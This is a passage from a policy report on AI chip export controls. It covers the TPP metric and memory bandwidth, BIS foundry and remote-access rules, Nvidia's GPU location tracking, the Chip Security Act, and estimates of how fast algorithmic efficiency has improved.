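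These are gaps between Nvidia's products, and the calculation assumes that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap would last. They point out that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, yet rival industries in the United States and continental Europe obtained the technology. The example shows that an export ban can fail in the long run, but a government might be satisfied with a delay of several years. Textile machines also didn't double in speed every year and a half, so a copied machine stayed competitive for much longer than a copied GPU would.

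### Where TPP ranks chips badly

TPP measures only arithmetic, so it ranks chips well for most of training and for prefill, but badly for decode. The table compares the H100 and H20 on both phases of inference, using the 70-gigabyte Llama model and the roofline calculation from earlier. The speeds are upper limits.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
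| Thousand-token prompts read per second | 14 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Tokens written per second, one user | 48 | 57 | 1.2 |
| Users who fit in memory, with 1 gigabyte of cache each | 10 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Tokens written per second, all those users | 420 | 1,080 | 2.6 |

The H20 is one of the weakest data-centre GPUs in Nvidia's current range by TPP, yet it can generate text faster than an H100. Even when serving 26 users, it uses only about half its arithmetic capacity. A company that mostly runs finished models could therefore largely do without the parts Nvidia disabled.

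The H20 does less well on long new prompts, which it processes at about a seventh of the H100's speed. This slowness matters less for coding agents if their long histories stay in the cache.

A chip with a low TPP can help produce a stronger model as well as run it, so distinguishing training from inference doesn't solve the problem either. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is decode, so a company could use H20s to generate the practice answers and a smaller number of faster chips to update the weights.

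TPP is also a poor measure of the speed gained from short number formats. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so their product stays the same. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000 at either its 8-bit speed (4,500 × 8) or its 4-bit speed (9,000 × 4). If Nvidia removed the 4-bit circuits, the chip's TPP would not change, although it could no longer run a 4-bit model at double speed.

The GB300 has the opposite problem. Its 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 60,000 at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 bits, and the export rules use the higher figure. The GB300's TPP is therefore 1.6 times Ironwood's 36,912, though the two chips trained DeepSeek-V3 at about the same speed in the MLPerf tests. Some of the GB300's extra TPP is only useful for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers.

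TPP is still useful. An H100 is a much better training chip than an H20, and the gap in TPP reflects that. The measure is also easy to calculate from a data sheet and works for any chip that multiplies numbers. BIS's November 2026 rule extends it to whole data centres, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s. But when chips rank differently for two jobs, a single number can't give the right ranking for both.

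### What a memory measure would add

The simplest change would be to add a separate threshold for memory bandwidth and require a licence for any chip that crossed it or any of the existing ones. A threshold of 3,000 gigabytes per second would cover the H20 without changing the treatment of gaming GPUs with slower memory. Reducing a chip's arithmetic performance, Nvidia's usual response to new rules, would no longer be enough to avoid the licence requirement.

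But the bandwidth limit would miss chips that keep the weights in SRAM, because BIS's January 2026 terms define total DRAM bandwidth as the rate at which a chip exchanges data with DRAM. Groq's first chip can read its SRAM at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, more than 12 times the limit, but it passes because it has no DRAM for weights. The Cerebras wafer would also pass on bandwidth, but its TPP is far above 21,000.

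Counting SRAM would cause a different problem, because every modern processor has some. An H100's streaming multiprocessors can together read about 30,000 gigabytes per second from the small SRAM stores beside their arithmetic circuits. That speed helps with numbers they are about to multiply, but the stores are far too small to hold a large model's weights. A bandwidth rule that included all SRAM would make an H100 look nearly as similar to Groq's chip as to a TPU, and it would probably cover ordinary server processors too.

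Memory capacity helps separate these cases, since the 70-gigabyte model fits on a single H20 but needs 305 Groq chips. A rule could count bandwidth only for memory above a minimum size, but a designer could then divide a large SRAM into smaller blocks to stay below that size, just as Nvidia slowed its links in response to the 2022 rule. Measuring the whole system a customer orders may make more sense for SRAM chips.

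BIS could instead combine arithmetic and memory into one score. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index does this for AI agents and rates a GB300 as equal to eight H200s, whereas TPP rates it as equal to about four. Counting memory would therefore make some export-approved chips look better and others worse. It would raise the H20 relative to the H100 but lower the H200 relative to Nvidia's newest GPUs.

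Such a score depends on the choice of workload. Epoch AI assumes very long requests, and a different assumption would change the ranking. That is acceptable in research, which can be revised, but a company that spends years designing a chip needs to know whether it will be able to export it. A score based on agent workloads might also be a poor measure of training performance, so BIS would probably still need TPP alongside it.

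The best measure also depends on what the government wants to prevent. If it mainly wants to stop the training of new leading models from scratch, TPP is a reasonable guide, and allowing chips like the H20 makes some sense. If it wants to limit how many AI agents a rival can run, leaving memory out is a serious mistake. A rule that covered memory would also affect a larger number of ordinary businesses, because companies that run chatbots or translation services need the same memory bandwidth.

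BIS already collects much of the data it would need to try another measure. Under the January terms, anyone who applies to export an H200-class chip must report its TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link bandwidth, packaged memory capacity and peak power use. So far, BIS has set numerical limits only for TPP and DRAM bandwidth, so a chip can have any link speed and any amount of packaged memory.

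## Where controls can be applied: factory, designer, chip and data centre

Governments can control AI chips through the factories that make them, the companies that design them, the chips themselves or the data centres that run them. How narrow these controls can be depends on whether AI developers need specialised chips. If they do, a government can concentrate on a few manufacturers and the largest data centres. If ordinary computers or gaming GPUs are good enough, it has to regulate products that millions of people own, or accept that some developers will get around its controls.

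### Whether ordinary hardware is good enough

The sceptical forum post from the first section relied on SLIDE, a method for training neural networks on CPUs. In many networks, most units output zero for any given input, so a chip that computes all of them does much unnecessary work. SLIDE uses hashing, a quick way of looking up similar items, to guess which units will be active, and computes only those. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that a 44-core CPU trained a network this way 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100 GPU. With help from Intel, they later raised this to as much as 7 times.

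If SLIDE had worked equally well for leading models, controls on AI chips would have missed the CPUs that could train them. Used CPUs are easy to buy, and many existing supercomputers are full of them. But the post gave reasons to doubt that this would happen. SLIDE needs networks in which few units are active, and nobody had shown that it worked on very large systems. Few researchers had adopted it, whereas transformers had spread through most of AI in about three years. Developers have since turned to mixture-of-experts models, which also skip most of the network but still run on GPUs and TPUs.

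Gaming GPUs are a more serious challenge because they are good at the kind of arithmetic AI needs. The RTX 5090 has 42% of the H100's TPP, but only 32 gigabytes of memory. With 4-bit weights, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so it would need 44 of these cards or five GB300s, before counting caches. The cards exchange data at about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, one-fourteenth the speed of a GB200's links, so training a leading model on thousands of them would be extremely slow.

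So the commodity-hardware argument is weak for training the largest models but strong for running small ones. An 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a gaming PC, so no practical chip control could stop people from using it.

### What makes computing power governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the four reasons for regulating computing power listed in the first section. It also describes three ways governments can use computing power: to find out who is able to develop advanced AI, to steer resources towards or away from particular projects, and to enforce rules by cutting off access. It warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power. All four reasons apply to both GPUs and ASICs, but not equally.

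| Reason | GPU sold to thousands of customers | ASIC built for one company |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect it | Large clusters are conspicuous, but many chips go to smaller sites | Most chips are in a few large data centres |
| Governments can deny access | A licence can block a sale, but a buyer can resell the chips | The owner rents out access and rarely sells the chips |
| Regulators can count it | Specifications are public, but there are many owners to ask | There is one owner to ask, but it may publish little |
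| Few companies produce it | One designer dominates, and TSMC makes most of the chips | TSMC makes most of these too, but the number of designers is growing |

The right-hand column describes TPUs as Google used to handle them. Google and Broadcom are delivering complete systems to Anthropic and others, so TPUs are becoming more like GPUs in this respect.

### At the factory

A factory can't look up the rated speed of a custom chip that has no data sheet yet. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore issued a rule for foundries and for companies that package and test chips. The factory must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in paragraph a of entry 3A090, the strictest category, unless someone it may rely on attests otherwise. The presumption applies to chips made on 16/14-nanometre or newer processes, subject to criteria for the number of transistors, according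 to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

Under the original rule, a trusted packaging company could rebut the presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor with 20 billion would pass this test, while an H100, with 80 billion, would fail.

Under the rule, an "approved" designer is on a list of companies that BIS has vetted. An "authorized" designer isn't on that list but has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from one of two groups that the United States trusts. Since November 2026, a factory or packaging company has needed a licence to transfer certain paragraph a chips anywhere in the world if the chips' designer has neither status. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't become authorized, so the change disrupts their business immediately unless BIS has already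 approved them.

The November rule also closed most of the fast-track route through trusted packaging companies. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in other countries. South Korea's packaging industry and Samsung's foundry could lose business as a result.

These checks work better for custom chips than for GPUs. A company that orders its own AI chip usually plans to use it, so checking the designer largely establishes who will have the chips. Approving Nvidia as a designer gives a regulator no information about the thousands of customers who will later buy its GPUs. Broadcom is an intermediate case because it turns several companies' plans into finished designs, so a factory may know only Broadcom and not the final user.

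A test based on transistors and manufacturing processes also catches many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The 16/14-nanometre process is about ten years old, and manufacturers use it to make chips for televisions and cars. Nikkei Asia reported in November that TSMC had paused several shipments, including some for designers outside China, while it checked whether they complied. TSMC hasn't confirmed this. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected phone and self-driving processors and would delay start-ups across Asia.

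Controls on memory and chipmaking tools apply even earlier. A Chinese company that designs its own accelerator can avoid the rules on finished foreign chips, but it still needs high-bandwidth memory and a factory. The December 2024 rules that restricted the memory also extended US authority over tools. According to Mondaq, the United States now claims control over foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one US-origin chip, and it presumes that all foreign-made tools do. It restricts some tools for all of China and nearly all the others for named factories that make, or may soon make, advanced chips.

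Congress is considering going further with the Match Act. The bill would have US officials negotiate with allies first and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Lawmakers replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement to get US permission. The Dutch toolmaker ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, objects to losing sales there.

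These controls affect Chinese factories' production of both GPUs and ASICs, along with any ordinary chips that need the same tools.

### In the chip: location

Once a GPU leaves the factory, a regulator needs to know where it is. One method is to measure how quickly the chip responds to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow response proves much less, since the network may be busy.

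The server also has to verify which chip replied. Usually, the chip signs its replies with a secret key stored inside it. Without such a key, a different device near the server could reply in the chip's place.

Nvidia already offers a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). An open-source program on the customer's server collects the data and sends it to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only for Blackwell and Rubin. It therefore cannot do so for the H200, a Hopper chip that BIS may license for China.

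On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but hasn't disclosed any penalties for those who refuse to cooperate (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

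The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 3–4% of the 2.5 to 3 million Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had sold by October 2025. Coverage also doesn't measure how well the tool would work against an owner who wanted to hide a chip. Someone who had smuggled GPUs would have no reason to keep the program running. A missing signal could alert Nvidia, but somebody would then have to check in person.

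### In the chip: use

A chip's location doesn't show what it is doing or for whom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 study by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. The table gives the study's ratings for five ways of monitoring use.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Rating |
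|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Data the providers already keep | Currently deployable |
| Recognising AI training from patterns of activity | Data on power, networks, processors and memory | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it doesn't |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Ownership records and a stated purpose | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Electricity meters | Currently deployable for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI work |
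| Counting operations inside the chip | Counters that the owner can't alter | Requires R&D |

The mechanisms that are ready work for both GPUs and ASICs because they don't require any change to the chip, but they have clear limits. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who tries to disguise the work. Power meters can't distinguish AI from a large climate simulation.

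On the same scale, the top rating requires a working prototype or product. Nvidia's location tool seems to meet that standard for customers who cooperate, though its resistance to tampering is much less certain.

Ansari compares three designs for counting operations inside a chip. The cheapest reuses the performance counters already in an H100, which track operations, memory use and data sent to other chips. Nvidia built these counters to help engineers find faults. Because software can access them, they offer little protection against a dishonest owner.

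A second design puts thousands of small security blocks among the chip's circuits. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence when it runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The third design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it checks all the data going in and out. This processor is easier to protect physically, but if it fails, the whole system fails. Nobody has published figures for how much it would slow the chip down.

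Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. After those five and a half to eight years, chipmaking may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to take part.

### Whether Nvidia's scheme would work for TPUs

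Measuring a reply's delay works with any chip, but Nvidia's software and keys work only with Nvidia's hardware. To do the same with TPUs, Google would have to give each one a key that its owner couldn't copy, write software to sign replies and arrange for someone to check them. This doesn't look especially difficult, because one version of Google's newest TPU is for confidential inference, which normally depends on a chip being able to prove its identity.

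When Google runs its own TPUs, it is both their maker and their owner, so a regulator that relied on Google's software to check them would be trusting Google to report on itself. An outside inspector would be more useful in that case. When TPUs are in Anthropic's data centres, Google could check on them much as Nvidia checks on GPUs.

A stolen TPU is also probably less useful than a stolen GPU. GPUs fit into servers from many manufacturers and run widely available software, while TPUs depend on Google's own boards, links and compiler. A smuggler would therefore have trouble finding a buyer who could use just a few TPUs.

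Controls that count operations are harder to extend from one company's chips to another's. Each company would have to add security blocks to its own designs, so even with a scheme for Nvidia's chips, Google, Amazon, Broadcom and their customers would have to develop their own. A regulator would have to wait longer for every company to do this as more of them design their own chips.

### The Chip Security Act

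The Chip Security Act would turn voluntary tracking into a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to foreign countries.

The mechanism can be outside the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes software, hardware and periodic inspections, and Commerce would choose between them. If it chose inspections, Google could comply without redesigning its TPUs. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for periodic inspections and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be.

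The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, said in March that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account easier to believe, at least for basic tracking.

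Eastland reports that in early December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

The privacy objection depends on what the mechanism reports. A location check needs only a chip's identity and the time it took to reply. Fleet Intelligence collects broader data about the server, and a usage meter could reveal when a company was training a large model. Commerce could reduce the privacy risk by asking operators to report only whether a customer had passed a set number of chip-hours, which they can work out without looking at the customer's code or data.

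Security is a stronger objection to some mechanisms than to others. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that chips shouldn't have "kill switches" or back doors, because hackers could exploit them. That is a good reason for caution with licence blocks that can stop a chip, since anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with the intended target. A mechanism that only reports location can't shut down chips, although its software could still contain flaws.

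Either kind could reduce sales. A few days before Nvidia's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Buyers in friendly countries may also dislike a chip that sends data to an American company, and some could choose a less capable chip that doesn't.

### At the data centre

Even perfect location tracking would miss a company that rents chips legally abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips but appeared to be free to rent them in neighbouring countries.

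BIS tried to address this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing power provided to companies based elsewhere also counts if their ultimate parent is in one of those places.

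The rule covers the processors in 3A090 and the systems that contain them, but not memory sold separately. Because the threshold uses TPP, the number of chips it allows varies widely. The table applies the ratings from the previous section.

| Chip | TPP | Smallest number above 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 596 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
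| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | 326 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

TPP overstates the GB300's lead over Ironwood in work such as training DeepSeek-V3, so a customer could do roughly 60% more training of that kind on Ironwood than on the GB300 before reaching the threshold.

The threshold is low compared with the computing power leading developers use. At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 1.5 million trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the repealed US executive order. It could still train smaller models and run many AI agents.

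Operators can't stay below the threshold by dividing one system between sites. BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share work and resources, even if the links are only digital, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that rents smaller amounts from unrelated operators is harder to detect, because no single operator sees the total.

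Under the rule, suppliers must find out how a data centre checks the companies that rent from it, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The restriction also covers customers who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

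A licence may become necessary years after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Germany installs GPUs for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the details to BIS. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this by giving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

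BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. According to Holland & Knight, a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Companies headquartered in the US don't need a licence for the first five countries, but the exporter must report shipments monthly. Google can therefore send TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore more easily than a Malaysian neocloud can buy Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft gets the same advantage when it buys GPUs, because the exemption depends on who owns the chips rather than what kind they are.

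### What the rule replaced

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with different conditions for different groups of countries. Trusted companies could have applied for a single authorisation to build data centres in many places. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some advanced AI models, as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sets out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

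Its replacement does not control sales to most allied countries unless a restricted company is involved. It also drops the control on model weights, so US policy once again depends mainly on controlling hardware. BIS kept its broad claim of authority over foreign-made chips that rely on US technology. Without that authority, it could do little about chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

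Lawyers have criticised BIS's account of its older rules. Since 2023, BIS has required licences for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half the computing power. The National Law Review article objects that the 2023 rule didn't mention renting, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's legal claims contestable. Companies that thought they were following the law may now have to decide whether to report themselves.

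Events in November also strengthened the case for checking data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped provide restricted chips to China. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them. Checks on the factory or on Nvidia, the chip designer, wouldn't have found a problem like this.

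Chips can also reach China through direct sales. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill that lawmakers want to attach to the defence package, would block sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

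Under the November rule, BIS can regulate remote access only by attaching conditions to the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce license remote access itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Commerce could then regulate the rental of a TPU in Google's cloud even if no chip is shipped or transferred.

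## How much better algorithms reduce the computation needed

Limits on chips restrict how much computation a developer can do, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. Algorithmic progress is the reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers usually count improvements in training data as well as in algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls it "software progress".

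Effective compute puts the chips and the methods into one number:

```
effective compute = computation performed × gain in efficiency since a chosen date
```

Suppose a model needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. If efficiency triples every year, the same model will need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, after three years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, it will need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>3</sup>, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A cluster at the new US threshold of 12 million TPP would take more than five years to train the model today. After three years, it would take about ten weeks at the threefold rate or nine days at the sixfold rate. A developer who still used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have 27 or 216 times as much effective compute as today.

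Gains from better algorithms multiply with the growth in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold growth a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. On those figures, algorithms contribute almost as much as better chips and bigger budgets combined.

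### Estimating the rate from past models

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-created 15 image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the chosen target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But it might need an impractical amount to reach a hard target, and then better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

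Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues avoided picking a single target in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started from a known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

```
loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β
```

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants. Ho's team then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and estimated how much more by fitting the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period.

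The original 95% interval, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8- to 5.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, probably this one. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64. Ho's formula treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, an assumption he now calls clearly false. He also cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The study also ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

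Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. From 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they placed every model on one scale of capability, where GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They related a model's capability to its training computation like this:

```
capability = k × ln(training computation) + b
```

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Finding k required models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about sixfold.

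Dividing by k makes the result very sensitive to the choice of family:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7–50 |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Sixfold is a fair central estimate, but twelve models from one company are weak evidence for it.

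### Catching up with an existing model

It is easier for a developer to match last year's best model than to build next year's. Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher looked for models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less computation than any earlier model. A line through those models shows the rate of decline.

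On the median trend line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. An average using Scher's own weights gave 57-fold, the figure behind the title. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, a sign that some rest on few models. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One pair of models makes the high rate easier to believe. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation. That works out to a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model writes far more tokens before it answers and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

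In the discussion under the post, Scher responded to the objection that two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had set the starting points too high. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. But inefficient starting models can still make algorithmic progress look faster than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3's level about a week after Grok 3 came out, apparently with much less computation, and a week is too short for a new generation of algorithms to explain the difference. Later developers may also have trained their models with these benchmarks in mind.

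Progress at the frontier is harder to observe. Measuring it would require finding out how much computation last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model, and nobody runs that experiment because it would be enormously expensive. Progress is probably slower at the frontier than in catching up, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs, knows that the goal is reachable, and may have read how the leader got there.

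*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, in one set of models, the computation behind the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the computation needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. Developers also differed by as much as 61-fold in how much computation they needed for the same result. On a logarithmic scale, shared improvements account for about a fifth of the leaders' combined gain from computation and shared algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' figures, algorithms account for slightly more than half of frontier progress, partly because those figures also include any improvements the leading companies kept to themselves.

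### Where the gains came from

If efficiency really rose 22,000-fold in eleven years, we should be able to list the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how many times more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. This multiple is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and the new one 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the gain is 2.

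The experiments covered the simple functions between layers, ways of encoding word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range), and the rules for how far and in which direction to adjust the weights. Most of these changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gives a predicted factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9. Adding published estimates for sparse experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

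The missing gains seem to come from improvements that help more as training runs grow. Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time. The transformer's 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM applies at a fairly high loss. At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, the advantage was 29-fold.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an old method needs 1,000 times as much computation each time it halves its avoidable error, and a new method needs 100 times as much. The gap between them then widens with each halving.

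| Avoidable error | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| One half | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10 |
| One quarter | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 100 |
| One eighth | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,000 |

The new method is the same in every row. But if developers move down one row every few years because their budgets grow, a researcher who compares each new model with the old method will still measure rapid algorithmic progress.

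Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the move from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Researchers had followed advice from 2020 to add data more slowly than parameters, until a 2022 study found that the two should grow equally. All other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two improvements depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The transformer alone makes up 72%, compared with only about 20% in Ho's 2024 paper.

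The measured rate of efficiency gain depends on the baseline algorithm. Compared with LSTMs, a series of increasingly large transformers with sparse experts appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that capabilities would eventually stagnate if all progress were of this kind and computing power stopped growing. It adds that researchers limited to a fixed amount of computation might start looking for methods that suit small runs.

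The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny even by 2019 standards, so the results for large models are extrapolations across more than four orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Reassuringly, the same two improvements still account for most of the gain if the difference between the two scaling rates is 25% larger or smaller. It seems safe to conclude that a large part of measured progress depends on scale, though the share may not be exactly 88%.

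### Advances that need large training runs and advances that don't

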